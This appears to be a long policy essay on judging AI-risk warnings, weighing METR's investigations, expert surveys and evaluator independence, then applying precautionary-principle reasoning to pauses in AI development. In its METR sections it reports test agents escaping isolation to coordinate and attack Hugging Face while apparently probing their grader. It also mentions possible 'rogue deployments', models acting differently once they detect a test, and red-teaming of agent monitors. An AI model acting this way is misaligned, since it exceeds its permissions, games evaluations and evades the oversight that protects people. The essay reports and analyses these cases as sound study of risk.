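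| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | About 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio | Mainly the UK government | Nothing directly, but companies produced some of the research it cites |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | AI Impacts, a research group | Charitable donors | Nothing |
| Survey of 272 experts on AI risk, 2025 | University researchers | Commonwealth Bank of Australia | Nothing |

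### The attack on Hugging Face

METR published its investigation on 26 August. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents, which it had supposedly isolated from one another. METR found that the agents had exchanged tens of thousands of messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how the test's scoring program graded them.

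METR's list of its assessments, *Featured Research*, labels this one a partnership, so METR relied on OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI could have withheld something, but a company has more reason to hide records that make an accident look worse than records that make it look better, so this dependence is a poor reason to think METR exaggerated. METR's president, Chris Painter, also gave the Senate written testimony about the attack on 30 September, according to METR's *Updates*, and knowingly lying to Congress is a crime.

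The investigation shows that agents from a leading company can attack another company without being instructed to. It can't show how often this will happen or how much damage more capable agents would do.

METR had warned of something similar in May, after examining internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* notes that the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. The July attack makes METR's conclusion look less speculative, though it doesn't prove that METR was right in May.

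### Testing the models

In April 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview's ability to attack computer networks. One test used a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, which the institute estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to capture the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. It also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises.

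The simulated network had no defenders looking for intruders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target. But the institute's tests, which Anthropic didn't run, support Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually good at hacking.

Tests of this kind measure what a model can do when asked, but it is harder to test what it would do unasked. METR describes a study in which Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. Recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake. A model that behaves well when it detects a test may behave worse elsewhere, so a good result is less reassuring than it seems. A bad result can also mislead if the model treats an obviously artificial setting as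 a game.

Outsiders can test a model without permission if its developer has published the weights. Of the 22 assessments METR lists since 2023, only three had no company involvement, and all three were of Chinese open models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team. Open models usually trail the best closed ones, so outsiders can often check a company's claims by testing an open model of similar ability, but only months after the company made them.

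### The pace of Anthropic's research

METR has since examined Amodei's claim that progress had become "drastically faster". Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, studying records of training and computing power, the test scores of unreleased models and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their main conclusion, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

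Their most direct measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many standard tests. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The index covers tasks that are easy to mark, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI use in research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

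Anthropic's employees gave a much more dramatic figure in informal polls on the company's messaging system, estimating that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do. If METR had wanted to cause as much alarm as possible, it would have given the polls more weight.

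*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public. According to METR's statement on the redactions, reproduced in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR was still free to publish its overall conclusions and to disclose whether they depended on the missing material. Because of the redactions, readers have to take METR's word for much of its argument. They no longer have to trust Anthropic to report its own speed, but METR conceded that they have to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal.

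Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. A company would want to keep such details secret whether it believed its warnings or only wanted to stay ahead.

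Public data support part of METR's finding. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability. But it attributed the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. That is different from AI speeding up its own development. As thezvi notes, someone looking only at released models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic has not released the models behind METR's findings.

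OpenAI's figures support the same conclusion. *Research acceleration* estimates that the share of research tasks OpenAI's agents could complete alone, out of those that would take a person two to four hours, rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. This is testimony from a company that wants customers to think its agents are capable, although OpenAI also says that people remain central to its research.

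After METR's report, some prominent researchers became much more worried. According to thezvi, Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation from which METR later separated, wrote of a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Thezvi thought people were revising their forecasts too far. These reactions add little to the evidence, because Christiano and the others were responding to the report.

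### What experts think

The International AI Safety Report reviews published research, so readers can look up most of its sources. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl write in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD back the report. The February 2026 edition found that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control but were improving in relevant areas, and that experts disagreed about how likely such an escape was.

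The international report is a review that collects other people's observations. foxphilip's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes METR's chart of the length of tasks AI agents can complete as a key reference for the report. Someone who cites both the report and the chart is partly counting the same measurements twice.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk, conducted over three rounds in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings and reasons anonymously, read one another's answers and then revise their own. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as before. The highest figure reported was 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%), for AI with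 dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design. Even with practical precautions, five risks stayed above 10%.

The researchers defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion, so the definition includes events far less severe than extinction, and the experts' figures are not estimates of the chance of extinction. The figures also look too high when combined. If the 24 risks were independent, with 18 at 10% and the other six at 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 89%. The risks overlap, so the combined chance implied by the experts' answers is lower, but they may have rated each risk without considering the combined chance.

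Saeri and his colleagues say the Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but did not influence the results. They declare no competing interests of their own but concede that some of the experts may work for organisations with a commercial or policy interest in AI. One participant was Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member. Because the answers are anonymous, readers can't tell whether people with such interests gave higher figures. People willing to complete three rounds of questions about AI risk are also probably more worried about it than AI researchers in general.

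AI Impacts avoided some of that problem in 2023 by inviting survey responses from researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues. About 15% replied, a total of 2,778 people. When AI Impacts asked about the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, the median answer was 5%. Another group was asked about the chance that human inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and its median answer was 10%. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, so either the wording influenced the answers or the groups happened to differ.

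The respondents had interests on both sides, since alarm could bring grants to some and restrictions to others. The survey also predates the agents that caused this year's alarm. It is less useful for judging the size of the risk than for showing that concern about extinction extends beyond a few executives and campaigners.

People with less at stake in AI gave lower figures. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions about world events, put it at 0.38%. The superforecasters might have been less biased than the specialists or have known less about AI, and nobody can score their answers before 2100.

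Some AI researchers think the danger of extinction is remote. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligent system would have reason to keep us alive. It could survive without us only if machines ran the whole economy, from mines to power stations, and people would have many chances to intervene before then.

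One of the four, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, is a vice president at Google, but we can judge their reasoning without knowing that. Their point about physical dependence is a strong argument against sudden extinction. It is weaker against a system that deceives or pays people to work for it. The only defence they offer against such a system is to train people and build software to resist manipulation. They also agree that misused or faulty AI could kill millions. Their argument does not rule out Amodei's botnet, which would need hijacked computers but no mines or power stations.

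### Is METR independent?

Critics disagree about which way METR's connections would bias it. Sacks has described METR as intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff. In 2025 he also argued that "propaganda money" from Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, had turned Americans against AI (Fortune, 2025). If METR is part of that campaign, it will exaggerate the danger. Karpf worries instead that evaluators close to Anthropic will be too gentle with the company.

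METR acknowledges many of the personal connections. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's admission that some staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project is one floor above, according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026). Gyges points out that an accountant would have to withdraw from an audit if he had lived with or dated the people he was auditing. The closest family connection to METR is indirect. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister.

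METR's funding is harder to trace. METR says it relies on donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its list of supporters includes donors recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is linked to the Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn. It also includes individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that bought Anthropic shares in 2024. So METR receives money from people connected with Anthropic's investors, as Sacks suggested.

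Coefficient Giving does not appear by name on METR's list. But Gyges traces $10 million to a programme at the RAND Corporation that Coefficient Giving had funded. He suspects everyone expected the money to reach METR, but concedes he can't prove it.

In September the blogger Kevin Bass went further, arguing in a post that drew nearly 5 million views that METR ultimately depends on Dustin Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* did not verify this and describes no payment from those shares to METR. Moskovitz has given the shares to a charitable foundation and says he gets no personal benefit from them. Coefficient Giving's chief executive says they did not go to his organisation. Forbes estimated that the donated stake could be as much as 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth about $12 billion at the company's valuation when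 it went public, so the foundation may gain a lot if Anthropic succeeds.

METR also confirms that AI companies give it a significant number of free tokens, the units of text by which they charge for using a model. Gyges thinks these are worth millions of dollars. METR would need free access to test an unreleased model in any case, but it also uses the tokens for other research and engineering. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could probably afford to pay for the tokens it uses in that other work.

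*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes METR's own test for a conflict of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". By that standard METR has a conflict, because a reasonable outsider would trust it somewhat less after learning about its donors and its office. How much less is a matter of judgement, which METR's record can inform.

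In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and publicly found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The reviewers criticised a staff survey for its small sample and loose questions, and thought Anthropic had overlooked a way in which AI could greatly speed up its research. The review is evidence that METR is willing to embarrass Anthropic, but it doesn't answer Sacks, because METR's complaint was that Anthropic had not been worried enough. METR's scepticism about the employees' productivity estimates answers him better, as does thezvi's observation that METR's staff had not expected to find much acceleration.

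Shared donors may be a bigger problem than any influence Anthropic has over METR. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone, and the AI Security Institute funds METR. Bak-Coleman shows that people move freely among AI companies, charities and the 12 groups in the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that assess AI. If these groups' friends and donors all think AI is dangerous, the groups might make the same mistake without being paid to, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Repeating METR's study with economists or statisticians from outside this circle would be more informative than another report from within it.

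### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators, who have employee-like access to a company, are meant to reduce how much the public has to trust it. They can notice problems that nobody chose to show them, whereas an ordinary outside tester sees only the model and records that the company hands over.

Anthropic began giving a METR team this kind of access in October, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026). METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and Accenture, a consulting firm, and has talked to Hugging Face. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess, but it pays Accenture for the work. Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Accenture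 also sells services that help clients adopt Claude, so a harsh assessment could hurt its own sales.

Karpf compares the arrangement with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from it, and missed the fraud that destroyed both firms. The comparison fits Accenture better than METR, which takes no fees, but Karpf's objection about pay applies to both. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the company employees working beside them will eventually apply for those employees' jobs, and won't want to offend a future employer. Matching the companies' salaries would require rich donors, many of whom have invested in AI. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, confirms that it has to compete with the companies for staff. Evaluators could accept a rule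 like the one for senior bank examiners, whom American law bars from joining a bank they supervised until a year after they leave the government.

Gyges objects that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. A bank, by contrast, can't legally dismiss its government supervisor. If Anthropic expelled METR, METR could say so publicly, and investors and legislators would think worse of Anthropic. That makes a sudden expulsion unlikely, but Anthropic could still gradually exclude the evaluators from meetings, and the evaluators could still soften their reports to keep their access.

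Gyges also doubts that METR, with about 35 employees, can oversee a company of thousands. METR itself said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not audited any model or provided meaningful oversight, and described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots. It has since done more. In 2026 one of its employees spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and another did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, a safety research group. Both exercises found new weaknesses. A few skilled people can therefore find serious problems, but they can't assure the public that they have found them all.

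### Which claims need the companies' word?

Someone who disregarded everything Anthropic and OpenAI say about themselves could still be confident that AI agents have attacked a real company without instructions, and that a frontier model can take over a simulated network. Public test scores are also fairly good evidence that AI has been improving faster. These are reasons for concern about cyberattacks in particular.

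The claim that AI is now speeding up its own development depends on METR's judgement of evidence the public can't see. Claims about particular unreleased models depend even more on the company that makes them. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, an unreleased "Model 2" in Anthropic's August risk report scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could replace the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Outsiders can't repeat that test without Anthropic's permission.

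Forecasts can't be checked in advance, even by people inside the companies. Amodei thought a swarm might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. If Anthropic is improving its models at 1.3 times the old rate, that period will bring as much progress as 8 to 16 months used to. At three times the old rate, it will bring as much as 18 to 36 months did. The danger could differ greatly between those two cases, and METR could not rule out either one, even after reading the evidence that Anthropic removed.

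## When does precaution justify restriction before a danger is proved?

A government has to choose an AI policy before it knows how fast AI is improving, because leaving developers alone is also a policy. The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require action against a serious danger before anyone has proved that it exists. These rules differ greatly in what they require of a government, and some give no usable guidance.

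### Weak and strong versions

Governments adopted a weak version of the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration. They agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread in Wisconsin and agreed on a stronger version. They wrote that people should take precautions against threats to health or the environment before science has fully established cause and effect, and that whoever proposes an activity should bear the burden of proof.

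Under the weak version, a legislator can't dismiss Amodei's warning merely because nobody has proved a swarm of agents could take over the internet. She can still reply that pacing would cost too much. Under the strong version, Anthropic would have to show that its next model was safe enough before building it. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct* (2026), a paper that doubts whether general intelligence helps a species survive, applies the strong version to artificial general intelligence. It would require developers to show that the risks are manageable, but would not prohibit development.

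How much a precautionary rule demands depends on its standard of proof. Nobody can prove that a model will never misbehave, so a government that insisted on certainty would in effect ban AI. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that supporters usually have a lower standard in mind. It also notes that if the law treats a product as safe until someone proves otherwise, its maker has a reason not to look for dangers, whereas a maker who has to demonstrate safety has a reason to run tests. That incentive to test is an advantage in AI, where the companies hold so much of the evidence, although they would still choose which tests to show the regulator.

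In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Cass Sunstein (2003) rejects the strong version of the principle because it "leads in no direction at all". If a regulator keeps a new drug off the market because of possible side effects, patients may die of the disease it would have treated, so the principle also forbids withholding the drug. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they consider one risk at a time, usually one that comes easily to mind, and because they dislike losses more than missed gains. He adds that interested parties exploit the principle, as European farmers did when they invoked precaution against American competitors who grew more genetically modified crops.

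Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* describes a dilemma raised by critics, who say that the weak version of the precautionary principle is trivial, since no reasonable person demands complete certainty, and that the strong version contradicts itself. The charge of triviality seems hasty, because the weak version would have been a good answer to the tobacco companies when they asked the public in 1954 to wait for more research.

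### Gardiner's core principle

Stephen Gardiner looked for a principle between these extremes in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). He started from maximin, a rule for choosing without probabilities, under which we take the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is absurdly cautious if we apply it to every decision. If one investment pays either $7 or $6 and another pays either $15 or $5, under maximin we would choose the first because its worst outcome is $1 better.

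The political philosopher John Rawls had defended maximin only for special circumstances, and Gardiner took his conditions from Rawls. According to the encyclopedia, he would use the rule when:

1. nobody can know the probabilities, or estimates of them are extremely insecure;
2. the decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the rule guarantees;
3. the options that the rule rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
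4. the outcomes are realistic.

Gardiner gives insurance as an everyday example. A family that would be ruined by a fire pays a small premium and doesn't much miss the money.

A delay in AI development fits the third condition if the danger is extinction, and supporters would say it fits the first. The second is harder to meet. Amodei thinks the benefits of AI are great, and a patient whose disease it might cure would care a good deal about gains above the minimum. A delay also doesn't guarantee a minimum, because the catastrophe might happen anyway. If the catastrophe would be a loss of 100 and the delay a loss of 1, the worst outcome is a loss of 101 with the delay and 100 without it, so under plain maximin the delay is the worse choice.

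Sven Ove Hansson found the same difficulty in an example retold in the encyclopedia. A lake is dying, and a chemical might save it but would harm animals that drink the water. The death of the lake counts as a loss of 12 and the harm to the animals as a loss of 5. Adding the chemical could lead to a loss of 17, if the lake dies anyway, while leaving the lake alone risks a loss of only 12, so maximin favours leaving it alone. A rival rule, minimax regret, compares how much worse each choice could turn out than the alternative. Adding the chemical could turn out 5 worse, if the chemical fails, and leaving the lake alone could turn out 7 worse, if the chemical would have worked, so this rule favours adding it. Both rules have supporters who call them precautionary.

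Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions select easy cases, in which a cheap measure is sure to prevent a catastrophe and almost any sensible rule would recommend it. The principle therefore gives little help with hard trade-offs. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that any single rule captures our intuitions, and suggests that a handful of precautionary practices in navigation capture them better. Gardiner's conditions are still useful as a checklist for AI because they reveal where people disagree. One person may reject a delay because they think extinction is unrealistic, and another because they think the benefits are too great to postpone. New evidence from METR could change only the first person's mind.

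### Proportion and consistency

Sunstein later argued, in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), that it makes sense to take precautions against the worst outcomes when some of them are catastrophic. One of his reasons is that people sometimes underestimate the expected value of a catastrophic loss. Another is that politicians may act too late, because they bear the burden of a precaution now and its benefits may arrive long after they have left office. His third reason is the distinction between risk, where we know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where we do not. His earlier objection still applies if the precaution might also cause a catastrophe.

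Steel answers that objection with a consistency test. He treats the principle as a template with three blanks: how bad the harm must be, how much evidence is needed, and what precaution follows. A government may fill in the blanks differently from case to case, but the completed rule must not also recommend against the precaution it supports. The government should choose the cheapest precaution that passes this test. Uncertainty must not become a reason to delay protecting people indefinitely.

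A rule to "ban anything that might possibly cause a catastrophe" would ban frontier AI, but it would also ban a halt, since a halt might possibly let a hostile government build the most powerful systems first. The rule therefore fails Steel's test. A narrower rule could require documented evidence that the activity can cause serious harm, and prescribe a short delay for safety work. The attack on Hugging Face, together with Amodei's inference from it, might meet that requirement. Nobody has comparable evidence that waiting six weeks would cause a catastrophe, so this rule can recommend the delay without also forbidding it, though it might forbid a much longer one.

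### The value of waiting

A government may also have reason to wait because it expects to learn something. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed this for decisions that destroy part of the natural world. Suppose a dam built today would be worth 60. It would flood a valley containing a rare plant that is equally likely to be worth 100, as the source of a medicine, or nothing. The valley is therefore worth 50 on average, and a government that had to choose today between building now and never building would build.

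Suppose the government can instead wait a year while botanists study the plant. The study costs it nothing, but a dam built a year late would be worth only 55. If the plant is valuable, the government keeps the valley and has 100. If not, it builds the dam and has 55. The average is 77.5, 17.5 more than it would get by building today. Waiting is better, even though the dam looked better than the valley, because the government can still build the dam later but can't recover the plant once it has flooded the valley.

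The gain depends on what the government learns. If it waited a year and learned nothing, it would still build the dam and have 55. Information therefore adds 22.5 to the value of waiting. Economists call this quasi-option value, because delaying is like buying an option, the right to choose later. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein recommends that regulators buy such options when a harm is irreversible and they lack information about its size and likelihood. The scientists who paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 did roughly this, and later relaxed the limits when tests reassured them.

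Arrow and Fisher's argument doesn't support every delay to AI. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that they assumed information would arrive with time whether or not development went ahead. Botanists can study a plant without building a dam, but researchers may need more capable models to learn how those models misbehave. Amodei relied on this point when he argued that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little. A delay is most valuable if researchers can keep studying the strongest existing models while developers wait to build stronger ones. Alan Randall's version of the precautionary principle, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accepts weaker evidence of danger for a remedy that is likely to produce more evidence.

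The argument also requires that the next step be hard to reverse. Finishing a training run is reversible in itself, because a company can switch off a model it controls. Publishing the weights is irreversible, because anyone may have copied them, and so is losing control of a system that resists correction. Delay also causes permanent losses. Lifting a moratorium doesn't restore the years that patients lost while waiting for a treatment. The OECD notes in its guidance on quasi-option value that the costs of a policy may be irreversible, as when a business has bought equipment with only one use.

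### How probable must the danger be?

Leave the value of information aside for now. If a government weighs losses by their probability, a restriction is worth its cost when

fall in the probability of catastrophe × loss from the catastrophe > cost of the restriction

Suppose a delay causes a loss of 1 unit and removes one twentieth of the risk. In the earlier example of expert warnings, the listener initially put the probability of the danger at 10%. It rose to either about 14% after a warning from an expert who gains from alarm, or 50% after a warning from a disinterested expert. The delay would reduce these three probabilities by 0.5, 0.7 and 2.5 percentage points, respectively.

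| Belief in the danger | Fall in probability | Benefit of delay if the loss is 1,000 | Benefit of delay if the loss is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, with no warning | 0.5 points | 5 | 0.5 |
| 14%, after the interested expert's warning | 0.7 points | 7 | 0.7 |
| 50%, after the disinterested expert's warning | 2.5 points | 25 | 2.5 |

If the loss is 1,000, a fall of 0.1 points is enough to justify the delay. All three beliefs favour delay, so the government should delay whatever the speaker's motive, even if it ignores the warning. If the loss is 100, the break-even fall is 1 point, and only the disinterested expert's warning justifies the delay, so the government needs to know whether the speaker gains from alarm.

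These numbers are illustrative, but they show when motive is worth arguing about. If the loss is below 40, even the disinterested warning would not justify the delay, and if it is above 200, the government should delay even without a warning. Between about 140 and 200, the interested expert's warning is just strong enough to change the decision, so a government that ignored him because of his interest would make a mistake.

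The result depends just as much on how well the remedy works. If the delay removed only one two-hundredth of the risk, the risk would fall by 0.05, 0.07 and 0.25 points, and the decision would depend on motive even with a loss of 1,000. A speaker who wants a slowdown can therefore mislead a government by exaggerating the slowdown's benefits, even while telling the truth about the danger. Amodei's belief that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk deserves as much scrutiny as his forecast about swarms.

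Putting dollar figures into the formula also shows why his warnings need to be judged separately. Suppose the delay costs $100 billion and the botnet he warns of would do $500 billion of damage. Even if the botnet were otherwise certain to come, removing a twentieth of the risk would save only $25 billion on average. The delay would have to remove more than a fifth of the risk to be worthwhile on those grounds alone. With these figures, a delay that removes only a twentieth would need the prospect of a much larger disaster to justify it, and the attack on Hugging Face is less direct evidence of such a disaster.

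The formula treats a 1% chance of losing 1,000 as equal to a certain loss of 10. Many people would pay more than 10 to avoid that chance, as they do when they buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that this kind of risk-avoidance is a better foundation for the precautionary principle than a dislike of unknown probabilities. If a government gave the catastrophe double weight, a loss of 100 would count as 200, and the 14% belief would justify the delay. People who agree about the danger and the speaker can still disagree about how cautious a government should be.

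### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Suppose a stranger demands $10 and threatens to kill a quadrillion people by magic if he doesn't get it. If there is one chance in a trillion that he means it and can do it, paying him saves 1,000 lives on average. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite reward justifies belief in God. Critics of AI warnings say the threshold argument has the same flaw, because it lets a large enough loss justify any restriction.

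One reply is to ignore dangers that are not plausible enough. Jeroen Hopster describes several philosophers' versions of this requirement, including Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement" and Gardiner's condition that outcomes be realistic. But a fixed cut-off can exclude many small risks that add up. If a government ignored 1,000 independent dangers that each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be almost 10%. Steel adds that a cut-off does not remove the contradiction in strong precaution, because the harm from the precaution may also be plausible enough to meet the cut-off.

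It is more helpful to ask how the danger would come about. The mugger offers no mechanism, and he is just as likely to kill the quadrillion people if he gets the money. Amodei's warning has steps that outsiders can examine, beginning with a real attack. Experts' probabilities are not tiny either. Few people would board an aeroplane with a 0.38% chance of crashing, and that is the probability the superforecasters gave for extinction from AI by 2100. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put extinction or a similar disaster at 5%.

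But the objection applies again when the loss has no limit. A writer who counts everyone who might live in the next million years can make the loss so large that the formula favours delay at any probability above zero, whatever the evidence. A government can guard against this by counting only people who are alive now or will be soon, and checking whether the restriction is still worthwhile. If it is, the case for restriction doesn't depend on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss.

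### Made-up numbers

Nobody has measured the chance of an AI catastrophe or how much a delay would reduce it. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) raises a similar problem for rules that would protect an AI system once its chance of being sentient passes a threshold. If we can't be confident which side of the threshold the system is on, we can't be confident in applying the rule. A government that puts a figure such as 10% into a formula may only be making a guess look like a calculation.

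The government can use the formula without estimating the probability of catastrophe, by working out how high it would have to be to justify a delay. If a delay removes one twentieth of the risk of a loss 1,000 times its own cost, it breaks even when the probability of that loss is 2%. The government then needs to decide only whether the danger is more or less likely than that. If it declines to decide and leaves AI unrestricted, it is still acting as though the probability were too low to justify the delay.

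Sometimes the answer depends on whose estimate is used. The researchers' 5% is above the break-even belief, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is below it. A precaution that cost a tenth as much and removed the same share of the risk would break even at 0.2%, so both groups' figures would support it. This is a practical reason to prefer the least costly measure, as Steel does, and it also explains why Zuckerberg could accept outside evaluators while rejecting a coordinated slowdown.

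Some economists think deep uncertainty strengthens the case for precaution. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the race to build artificial general intelligence, cites work by Martin Weitzman and others to show that aggressive precaution is justified when uncertainty about a catastrophe makes ordinary expected-value calculations break down. However, this reasoning can justify a restriction only if the restriction's worst effects are less severe or less uncertain than the catastrophe's.

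### Disasters that restriction might cause

A halt could itself cause a catastrophe if a reckless developer overtook the careful ones or if enforcement led to conflict. We can account for such dangers by subtracting the risk that the restriction adds from the risk that it removes. Suppose the delay in the example also created a 0.5-point chance of an equally bad disaster. At a belief of 10%, the delay would now bring no benefit. At 14%, it would still reduce the total risk by 0.2 points, which is worth 2 if the loss is 1,000. The interested expert's warning, which was irrelevant to the decision before, would now determine it.

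*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, argues that governments should set conservative limits on AI development because nobody knows where the catastrophic thresholds are. It also argues that enforcement has to be global because a developer anywhere would threaten everyone. But if enforcement meant confronting a nuclear-armed state, the same caution would apply to the confrontation, since nobody knows what would start a war either.

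Some restrictions may still be justified, because some are much less dangerous than others. A waiting period of a few weeks is unlikely to start a war or let a rival take over the world. A permanent worldwide ban might do either, so its supporters need evidence that it would remove more risk than it created. Between those two, how far a government can go depends on the practical drawbacks of halting AI development.

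### A reward for exaggeration

In the table, the speaker's motive stops mattering when the loss is 1,000. A speaker nobody trusts therefore has a reason to claim that the loss is 1,000 rather than 100. If listeners accept his figure, his interest affects their decision even though they had agreed it was irrelevant.

A government can judge for itself how bad it would be if everyone died, since we know roughly how many people are alive. The speaker adds the claim that a disaster could become that large. A careful government would ask him how likely each size of disaster is. Suppose he puts the chance of a loss of 100 at 10% and the chance of a loss of 10,000 at 0.5%. A delay that removed one twentieth of each risk would be worth 0.5 for the smaller disaster and 2.5 for the larger. If the delay itself caused a loss of 1, the case for it would depend on the 0.5% estimate, so the government should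 demand evidence for that estimate from other sources.

Opponents of restriction also have an incentive to exaggerate the harm they warn about. A chip seller can overstate the harm from delay, and a politician can say that losing the race to China would be as bad as any catastrophe Amodei describes. A government that asks for evidence of how bad a disaster would be has to ask these opponents for it too.

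## Would halting or slowing AI development work, and at what cost?

A government can't judge a claim about the harm of delay until it knows which delay the speaker means. People who want AI development to slow down disagree about whether it should stop for weeks or for decades, and about who should decide when it starts again.

### The six-month letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute used an open letter to ask all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Developers would spend the time writing shared safety rules, and governments would impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed it. No leading company announced a pause in response, although Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time.

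Musk signed the letter about two weeks after registering a new company, X.AI, in Nevada. He announced the company in July and released its first chatbot, Grok, in November. A pause at OpenAI would have given him time to hire researchers and buy chips, so the letter served his interests. He had been warning about AI for almost a decade, so he may also have been sincere. Yoshua Bengio, who had no such company to build, signed the same letter.

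Companies also could not have been sure which training runs the letter covered, because nobody knows exactly how powerful a model will be until after training. Some later proposals avoid this problem by limiting the amount of computation instead.

### Five proposals, from a treaty to a cap

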